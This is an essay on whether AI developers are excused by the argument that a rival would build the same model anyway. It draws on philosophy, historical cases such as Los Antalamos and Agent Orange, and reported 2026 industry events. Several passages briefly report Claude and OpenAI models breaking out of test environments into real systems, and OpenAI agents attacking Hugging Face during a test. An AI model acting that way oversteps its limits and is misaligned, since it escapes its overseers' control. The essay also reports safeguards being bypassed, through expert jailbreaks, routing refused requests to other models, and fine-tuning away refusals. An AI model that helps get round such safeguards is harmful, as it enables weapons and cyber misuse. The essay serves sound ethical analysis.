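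McMahan (2010), in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, disagrees. If Kamm were right, Jim would have some reason to put away his rifle and approach the captain in the hope of being invited to shoot, even if the captain was losing patience and might soon demand two deaths instead of one. The captain could also decide whether Jim shared the blame, just by speaking or keeping quiet. McMahan thinks Jim may shoot with or without an invitation, because either way he saves nineteen people.

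He thinks the lawyer, who could resign, acts wrongly, though the lawyer's professional role may excuse him. The landlord has a right not to be stopped from evicting the tenant, but this doesn't make the eviction permissible, and he can't give the lawyer a permission he doesn't have.

Even if Kamm is right, her argument does little to excuse AI developers. The captain proposed the killing to Jim, whereas the company built its model and put it on sale without any criminal proposing it. And a developer with an identical substitute doesn't save anyone. To make Jim's position similar, we would have to suppose that the captain will have all twenty captives shot whatever Jim does, and that Jim shoots one of them anyway. The man would have died at the same moment, so Jim makes no difference, but hardly anyone would think he was entitled to fire. Jim's act is worse than a developer's because he kills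 the man himself and means to, but the man's certain death still doesn't justify it.

### What is left of the excuse

A company may still owe a victim compensation even if a rival would have supplied the model in its place. Compensation is supposed to put the victim where she would have been without the company's act. She would still have been injured, but she would have had a claim against the rival. The company's act took that claim away, so she is worse off if the company refuses to pay. This argument works even for someone who judges an act only by the difference it makes, as long as the rival would really have had to pay.

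If several companies were involved, Barry and Øverland would first ask those who caused the harm to pay, and would divide the cost equally if nobody could tell which ones had caused it. Equal shares may therefore be a sensible way to divide compensation, even though they are a poor measure of blame. Barry and Øverland also think that people who profit from conduct like this shouldn't keep all the gains, even when they probably didn't contribute to the harm.

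The excuse is strongest as a reply to someone who asks the company to stop. Parfit pointed out that a consequentialist should refuse if refusing can't make things worse and there is even a slight chance that enough others will refuse too. But if a substitute is certain to step in, that chance is gone, and refusing usually leaves the developer worse off. A consequentialist then has no reason to stop for the victims' sake, though side effects may provide one. A deontologist or a virtue ethicist can still have a reason to stop, but has to accept that stopping won't spare anybody.

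The table assumes that the substitute is certain and would build exactly the same model.

| | Consequentialist | Deontological | Virtue-ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is building wrong? | Not because of the misuse, but side effects can make it wrong | It can be, though the reason against it is probably weaker | It depends on why the developer builds, and the substitute is often a convenient reason |
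| Is the developer to blame? | Perhaps, if it expected to do harm or didn't care | Yes, if building was wrong and it has no other excuse | More if it was looking for an excuse, less if it was honestly reluctant |
| What does it owe victims? | Whatever payments have the best results, which may include full compensation | Compensation, if it wronged them or supplied the means carelessly | Help that a just person would offer without waiting for a court order |
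| Does it have a reason to stop? | Only because of side effects | Yes, if taking part is wrong in itself | Yes, if building betrays its convictions or requires it to deceive itself |

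## Would someone else have built it?

In a thought experiment, we can assume that another developer would release the same model on the same day, but a real developer has to guess whether anyone would take its place, how soon, and with how much less care.

"Someone else will do it" is a much better excuse if they will do it next week than if they will do it in ten years, but people who use it seldom say how soon they mean. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of a model would cause 10 units of harm a month, and that a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model four months later. If the developer refuses, the harm starts four months later, so refusing prevents 40 units even though the rival's release was certain. It also forgoes four months of benefits.

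### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began because physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Two chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, disliked the idea of using science to make such a weapon. But he concluded that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, and he joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944.

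The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. German physicists did study fission, but in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and left them with a much smaller research effort. The Allies didn't confirm this until late 1944. Rotblat wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985 that once he learned the Germans had given up, he had no reason to be at Los Alamos. He left at the end of 1944. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

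Rotblat also explained why he thought the others stayed. Many were curious and wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they argued about how to use the bomb. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid that leaving would damage their careers. He thought most had few scruples and were content to let other people decide. By his account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944, while the United States was still at war with Germany, that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

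The case shows that a rival can be a good reason to start a project, and that people may continue it after that reason has gone. It also shows how long a mistake about a rival can last when both sides work in secret, since the Allies spent more than two years racing against a programme that hardly existed.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, only four years after the United States, so the bomb's history doesn't show that nobody else would have built it. But that gap isn't a fair measure of how soon a substitute would have arrived, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Without the Manhattan Project, the Soviet bomb would probably have taken longer. An AI developer that says others are close behind should ask how much they are learning from its work.

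### Mirror life

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness. For years, some biologists saw building one as an exciting long-term goal.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the paper. They wanted a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the scientists had been working towards making them, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had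 given up her own attempt to build a mirror cell.

They treated their likely substitutes as people who could read the same evidence and change their minds, though any of them could have said that someone else would make it if they didn't. This was realistic because few laboratories had the necessary skills, and those that did depended on funders who could refuse to pay.

But the scientists also gave up fairly little. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody had a product to withdraw or investors to disappoint. Researchers could also keep working on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without making anything that could reproduce. The case therefore shows that "someone else will build it" isn't always true, but it is weak evidence of what companies will do when the work is nearly finished and worth billions of dollars. It is also too recent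 to show that the restraint will last, since one determined laboratory could still go ahead.

### A few months apart

AI companies know much more about their rivals than Los Alamos knew about Germany, because anyone can buy access to the rivals' models and test them. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He has an interest in saying so, because close rivals make it harder to argue that Anthropic should stop, but customers would notice if he were badly wrong. If a leading American company refused to build its next model, somebody else would almost certainly build one about as capable, probably within months.

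Open-weight and Chinese models are further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A few months later it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. These figures are based on test scores, which don't always reflect how useful a model is, and they are already old for such a fast-moving field.

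For misuse, the lag between closed and open-weight models matters most. A careful company's safeguards protect the public from a given level of capability only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The same is true of a refusal to build, so the main benefit of either is the time gained.

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have still built good models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind. Amodei, who supports the controls, wrote that month that another recent DeepSeek model was close to American models seven to ten months older. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that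 the ban on chips was.

The chip controls probably widen the gap, since companies need many chips to train large models and to serve millions of customers, but nobody can observe how large the gap would be without them. The controls do much less to stop a criminal from running a model that is already public. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, the substitute was again learning partly from the original, which chip controls alone can't prevent.

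Amodei wrote in September 2026 that if democracies slow down by more than the American lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If the lead is seven months, then by his reasoning American companies could agree to slow down by almost seven months without losing it. Competition with China is therefore a reason against a long pause, but it doesn't explain why American companies should race each other in the meantime.

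Views about what is inevitable can also change quickly. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that even substantially slowing the technology was untenable, but eight months later he was asking the industry to slow down.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two. He now wrote on X that both companies were acting irresponsibly by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself, and were "gambling with our lives".

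Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were locked in a race, because they believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is Amodei's argument for building, but Coxon, an insider, gave it as a reason to leave. He thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine. Still, he thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. He worried more about loss of control than misuse, but developers use the same excuse for both.

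Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest. Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he left after four months and so gave up all of his. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, though he had criticised it just as publicly.

In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's staff may be overestimating their rivals' recklessness, much as the Allies overestimated the German bomb programme. But this is the impression of one man who had not been there long, and some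 critics said he had been there for only six weeks.

Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

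These statements are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, especially since they were embarrassing for a company about to sell shares to the public. They are much weaker evidence that the belief about rivals is true, because Hubinger can see how Anthropic trains its models but not how its competitors train theirs.

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. paddo thinks it spread widely because people still working at the companies confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until there was a federal regulator, though Sanders had been working on a bill before Coxon resigned.

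Amodei published his call to slow down four days after the resignation, and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had said that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei also suggested in an interview that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic, and Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

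Anthropic can presumably find another pretraining researcher, so Coxon's absence may make little difference to its next model. His influence came from giving his reasons, which is how Glover thought a refusal should influence others. But it is hard to say how much difference he made. More than 1,000 people in the industry, including Amodei, had already called for a coordinated slowdown in July. In his September essay, Amodei gave two other reasons for his change of mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

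### How rivals answered the call to slow down

Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. Elon Musk endorsed it within about an hour, Sam Altman by 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. Other executives were less enthusiastic over the next few days. The table draws on Berkowitz and on Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

| Executive | Answer |
|---|---|
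| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right"; competitors should also test each other's models |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, but expected progress to remain rapid |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was right, but the details needed work |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company should make its own models safe, and already had reason to |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Market forces were enough, and no new laws were needed |
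| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed deliberate pacing, but not under the control of a few companies |

These answers are evidence against the simplest form of the replaceability argument, which assumes that rivals will go as fast as they can whatever anyone else does. Three of Anthropic's most important competitors said they were willing to go more slowly. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026, which suggests he was prepared to give something up.

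Still, a company that agrees to slow down together with the others gives up little until they all agree. Zuckerberg's refusal also gives the others a reason to hesitate, because Meta would be free to catch up. Huang's company sells chips to the whole industry, so his confidence in market forces is no more impartial than Amodei's worries.

The executives also had political reasons to sound cautious. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly prioritizing safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

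### Has anyone slowed down?

The first independent evidence was discouraging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed its staff. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The finding shows how fast Anthropic was moving while Amodei asked everyone to slow down, but it doesn't show that he was insincere, because about a month of the period came before his essay and a large company can't change course in a few weeks.

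On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Constantin reports several other changes:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, which detect attempts at misuse, improve.
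- More than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capabilities leads, are moving to safety and security work.
- After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models.

If rivals are three months behind, a six-week delay gives up nearly half the lead. That loss is real but small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, a year with six weeks of no progress would still bring about 77% more progress than a year at the old speed. The true loss is probably smaller, because the delay affects only pretraining.

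The pause in general releases is more relevant to misuse, because it keeps a model away from most criminals until the safeguards are better. It also shows that Anthropic didn't think its existing safeguards were good enough for the model it was about to release.

There is little sign that other companies have slowed down since September. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, but that was before Amodei's essay. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the call for guardrails on 30 November, though it is easier to support new rules than to postpone a model.

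The September statements spread in the way Glover meant by a spiral. Coxon's resignation made it easier for his colleagues to speak, and Amodei's essay drew three endorsements in nine hours. The best example of a practice spreading is embedded evaluators, outsiders with offices and laptops inside the company. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and OpenAI followed. But evaluators watch what a company does and don't necessarily slow it down. To call this a spiral of restraint, we would need to see a second company postpone a model because the first had, and then a third. By early December, Anthropic's rivals had had little time to respond to its delay.

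### How much less care?

A careful developer's strongest claim is that whoever took its place would do more harm. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange in which Amodei defended Anthropic's record to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Amodei listed steps the company had taken for safety in the past year at a commercial cost: supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when doing so was politically dangerous; delaying its Mythos model; refusing to sell to companies based in China; and putting strong biological safeguards on its models. He also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

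This testimony comes from an interested party, but some of it has substance. Supporting a law and turning away customers are public acts, and Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, accepts that they were expensive. He adds that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did.

Calvin had listed nine complaints of his own. Several were about speed, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Others were about honesty and politics. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that a misconfiguration best explained the incidents, then later backed away from that explanation. It also sent Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei said the items about speed were ordinary business and predated his call to slow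 down. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better.

The most serious complaint is that Anthropic weakened its promise to stop. *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, says the company's 2023 policy promised to pause training if the risk was too high. Since February 2026 the policy has promised a delay only if Anthropic is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

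This puts the replaceability argument into the safety policy itself. If every company adopted the same rule, only the leader would have to slow down, and only until another company overtook it. The others would have no obligation to slow down, no matter how dangerous their models were. The old promise was stronger because it didn't depend on what other companies were doing.

The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic repeated its reasoning in June, saying that a company that paused alone would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. In November it delayed pretraining by six weeks anyway, without waiting for other companies to do the same. Either Amodei thinks six weeks is too short to lose the lead, or Anthropic had more room for restraint than it had said. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and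 society, told Scientific American in June that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). METR's findings somewhat support his view, though the delay is some evidence against it.

Outside evaluators could make it easier to judge such claims. Karpf doubts it, because bank supervisors have legal authority and evaluators at Anthropic don't. He also expects evaluators either to earn far less than the people they watch, and so want jobs at the company, or to depend on the same investors as the company for their pay. But METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It also published its finding about Anthropic's speed shortly before the company's stock market debut, when Anthropic had every reason to want good news and an evaluator under its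 influence would probably have waited.

Even if we accept everything on Amodei's list, it shows that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, not that criminals do less harm with its models than with a rival's. Showing that would require a direct comparison of the companies, for example of how often people get dangerous help from each model and how quickly each company notices. The public record doesn't allow such a comparison, and the available evidence doesn't put Anthropic clearly ahead. ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic and OpenAI announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Those were failures of control rather than misuse, and Amodei says Anthropic's were less severe, but they make it harder to assume that one company is careful and the other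 reckless.

So8res argues that, however Anthropic compares with its rivals, a company that says it is building something dangerous only because of the circumstances has an even greater responsibility to do everything it can to change them. By this standard, supporting SB 53 and asking Congress for a speed limit count in Anthropic's favour, and a draft bill that overrides stronger state laws counts against it. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough. A rival's lower standards may be a reason to prefer Anthropic to that rival, but they don't determine how careful Anthropic ought to be.

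## Can developers foresee and prevent misuse?

How careful an AI company should be depends partly on what misuse it can foresee and what it can do about it. Companies can expect misuse, but their ability to prevent it depends heavily on how they release their models and who wants to use them.

### Knowing that it will happen and knowing who will do it

An AI company is in much the same position as a lock-pick dealer who knows that ten of his customers will be burglars, but not which ten. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 10 million users, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of using its model for a serious crime this year. The company should expect about 100 of them to do so, and the chance that none will is practically zero. Even if it couldn't have known which users would commit these crimes, it could have known that some would.

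Knowing that some people will misuse a model allows different precautions from knowing who they are. A company that expects some misuse can train its model to refuse certain requests from everyone, or offer a dangerous feature only to customers it has checked, but it has to identify a criminal's account before it can close it.

Even good monitoring software may not reliably identify which of a company's users are criminals. Suppose 100 of its roughly 10 million users are criminals, and the software flags 95 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent users. That is about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged accounts belongs to a criminal. Closing them all would be unfair, so the company would have to investigate them instead. How well it can foresee misuse by individuals therefore depends partly on how much it is willing to spend on investigations.

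AI agents make it harder to predict who will use a hacking tool. Traditional hacking tools required enough skill that their makers had a rough idea who could use them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* argues that agents have removed much of the need for skill, so it is unclear in advance how many people will use them or how skilled those people will be.

### Arthur Galston and Agent Orange

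The American botanist Arthur Galston had neither kind of knowledge. In his doctoral research, finished in 1943, he tried to make soybeans flower early enough for Illinois farmers to harvest them before winter. He found that a small dose of a chemical called TIBA made the plants flower sooner, while a large dose made them drop their leaves and die (Chou, *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)*).

Years later, two scientists from Fort Detrick, a US Army research base, told him that his thesis had led them to investigate two other compounds that affect plant hormones, the active ingredients of Agent Orange. American forces sprayed Agent Orange over Vietnam to strip forests and destroy crops. It made up about 11.2 million of the 19 million gallons of herbicide they used there between 1962 and 1971.

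Galston had never worked on either compound. The army had been testing plant-killing chemicals since the Second World War, so it might well have found them without him. He still felt responsible, and at 85 he told an audience that he had "inadvertently found something which, further developed, was used as an instrument of war", Lambeck reported in the *Connecticut Post*.

It would be hard to blame Galston for the discovery. But by the mid-1960s he knew what the army was doing, and he was a Yale professor whose colleagues had elected him president of their professional society. In 1966 he prepared a resolution warning that the spraying endangered people as well as plants. It went to President Johnson as a petition and failed. Later tests found that one ingredient contained a dioxin, a highly toxic pollutant that caused birth defects in rodents. Galston and the biologist Matthew Meselson took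 the results to President Nixon's science adviser, whom Galston knew from his years at Caltech. Nixon ended the herbicide programme in 1970 and stopped the last spraying of Agent Orange in 1971.

Galston wrote in 1972 that he used to think scientists could avoid doing harm by not working on projects that people might turn to destructive ends. He had since learned that people could pervert almost any finding. He concluded that a scientist who cares about the consequences of a discovery has "to remain involved with it to the end".

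A duty to stay involved is different from a duty to abstain. If nobody can tell in advance which research will turn out to be dangerous, scientists can't prevent harm just by refusing to do dangerous research, and it would be absurd for them to refuse all research. But staying involved may not achieve much either. Galston couldn't withdraw his thesis, and the spraying went on for years after his petition. He also had an old colleague in the White House, which most scientists can't count on.

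### What AI companies know

AI companies have far more warning than Galston had, because they test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not give a skilled person meaningful help with dangerous biological research. The company can no longer rule out such help from its current models, so it has released the most recent ones with stricter limits on biological questions. Amodei's September essay named cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks of AI, so Anthropic couldn't claim to be surprised if somebody used Claude for either.

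Tests show what a model can do, but not whether anyone will use it to do harm. For that, companies look at what their customers have already tried. Anthropic released its report on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concentrates on the most notable ones:

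- A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, with a particular interest in Ukraine and military drones. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.
- Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.
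- A buyer used Claude to handle much of the paperwork for getting goods to Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls.
- In five biological cases, researchers used Claude for work on viruses, venoms or toxins that could also help somebody develop a weapon.

Anthropic concluded that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks, since single operators were running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only the accounts it caught, so we can't tell from them how common misuse is or how much harm it did.

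Other companies report similar things. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security business, describes attackers moving this year from asking chatbots for advice to having AI agents carry out multistage attacks. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reviewed earlier reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mostly used AI to speed up their ordinary work. It dates the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model to July 2026.

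In October OpenAI reported on two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America. They hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and who wrote much of the centre's material. Like Galston, these employees contributed to something they had no reasonable way of foreseeing. OpenAI did have a reasonable way of foreseeing it, since it had been publishing reports of this kind of misuse for more than two years.

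The reports also show how hard it is to recognise a particular misuser. In the Russian procurement case, each request looked ordinary, such as one for a price or a list of suppliers. In the biological cases, Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and doesn't assert that they intended any harm. If they intended none, these cases weren't strictly misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of it.

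### Does publishing a warning make a company more responsible?

A company that publishes such a report can hardly plead ignorance later. A lawyer for the victims of the next data theft could read the report out in court, so it might seem that the company should have kept quiet.

But responsibility depends on what a company knew or should have known, and Anthropic would have known the same things if it had published nothing. The report makes its responsibility for any later misuse easier to prove, but doesn't increase it. Keeping the findings secret would also have left the victims and other developers without a warning.

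The warning doesn't do much to reduce the company's responsibility either, and the company still has to take precautions. Someone who puts up a "Beware of the dog" sign shows that he knows his dog bites. This is better than knowing and putting up no sign, but if he leaves the gate open, the sign won't help a child who can't read. Few of the people whose identity records the Russian group stole will ever read a threat report, and reading one wouldn't have enabled them to prevent the theft.

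When a company announces that it has strengthened its safeguards against some kind of misuse, other people may rely on this and take fewer precautions themselves. The announcement can therefore give the company an additional obligation to make sure the safeguards work.

If every warning were treated as an admission of guilt, companies would learn to investigate less and publish less. It would be better to blame them for failing to investigate, so that they gain nothing by staying ignorant. A company that predicts misuse and builds anyway should still have to explain why the benefits justify the risk, as Amodei tries to do. A company that hasn't looked for dangers can't give that explanation.

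### How well safeguards hold

Most of the leading companies host their best models, meaning they run the models on computers they control and customers send in requests. The company can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, powers Galston did not have over his thesis.

In May 2026 Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at escaping the immune system. The request was connected to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers also arranged for other companies' more permissive models to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

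Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of some of the most dangerous work but may not have stopped that work. This resembles the replaceability argument, except that the misuser chooses the substitute. The possibility of substitution gives Anthropic a reason to get its competitors to refuse too, and Anthropic did share its findings with the affected companies. It is a weak reason to stop refusing, since the other models may be less useful and their makers may tighten their limits.

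The platform's customers also continued to use Claude through partner services that keep no record of messages. This protects honest customers' privacy, but a company that chooses to accept such an arrangement is partly responsible for the misuse it can't see.

In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the messages went to two of its weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. The researcher could get this help because Anthropic still offered older models with looser limits.

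The third case is harder to judge. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The safeguards let it through because the proposal was about weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous. A stricter rule would have stopped this application, but it would also have stopped people trying to develop vaccines.

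Anthropic found no malicious use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of someone illicitly copying a model's abilities. This is encouraging, but it includes only what the company detected, and all of these findings come from Anthropic, whose safeguards are in question. An independent test, though a year old, was less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. It also found that safeguards were improving. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

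A safeguard that determined experts can defeat may still be very useful. If it stops 99 out of 100 attempts at fraud, it prevents nearly all the harm. It is much less adequate against a catastrophe that only has to happen once, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. As with the unilateralist's curse, small chances add up. If 100 people each make one independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

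### Open weights

A company that publishes its model's weights gives up nearly all of these powers, and its safeguards may not survive. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) give the example of a developer who trains a model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Someone else who modifies the model could potentially undo that training. A modification can also increase the danger unintentionally, by improving an ability that is also useful to criminals.

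Williams and colleagues think a model's original developer is unlikely to be able to predict or prevent the risks of every possible modification. The developer could still have predicted that somebody would make a harmful one. They expect regulators will need to make original developers reduce these risks, partly because such developers are usually well resourced, while the people who modify models are numerous and spread across the world. They also warn that a developer afraid of the consequences may restrict these people too much, when they do much of the work of making models useful, for example in healthcare.

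The developer of an open-weight model has to take all its precautions before release. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that even this copy was less capable in those areas than a model it already hosted. This was a serious attempt at foresight, but the test used only techniques available in 2025, and people will still be able to modify the same weights with techniques developed later.

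A developer can still give good reasons for publishing a model's weights. Researchers can study the model closely, hospitals can use it without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody can cut off their access. But nobody can cut off criminals' access either. The developer therefore has to be confident about how everyone will use the model for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and that confidence is reasonable only if the model can't do very much harm.

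### When the state wants the technology

A government may also want to use a model in ways its developer opposes. It doesn't need the developer's permission if the weights are public, but a developer that hosts the model itself can try to set conditions, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

Anthropic was willing to supply the American military but wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. When Anthropic still refused in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which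 restricts military contractors from using its products in defence work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

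The government's objection is reasonable, because a commander can't rely on a system if its maker might change how it behaves during a war. Teller would have said that elected representatives should decide how to use it. But Anthropic had asked for conditions on its own product, not for the power to decide defence policy, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company, which it quickly did.

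To prevent misuse, a company needs to be able to monitor its model, change it and refuse customers. The court accepted that much the same ability could make a company a danger to its own government. The ruling gives a company that wants military contracts a reason to give up some of the control it needs to act responsibly.

The dispute also shows that a company can have some control over whether it takes part, even when it has little over the outcome. Anthropic refused and accepted the consequences, so it isn't responsible for what the Pentagon does with OpenAI's models. If the government had forced it to comply, it would have been more like the bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. But a developer, unlike the teller, can foresee being forced. Amodei's case for building depends partly on keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, which implies that democratic governments will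 use the technology. He should have considered what a government he disagreed with might do with it before he built it.

### How control affects responsibility

| Case | What the developer can foresee | What it can do | Its responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galston's thesis | Almost nothing in 1943 | Campaign, once he learns of the use | No blame for the discovery, but a duty to speak out afterwards |
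| Hosted model | The kinds of misuse, and sometimes the misuser | Refuse requests, monitor and close accounts | Continues for as long as it offers the model, and increases with each warning it ignores |
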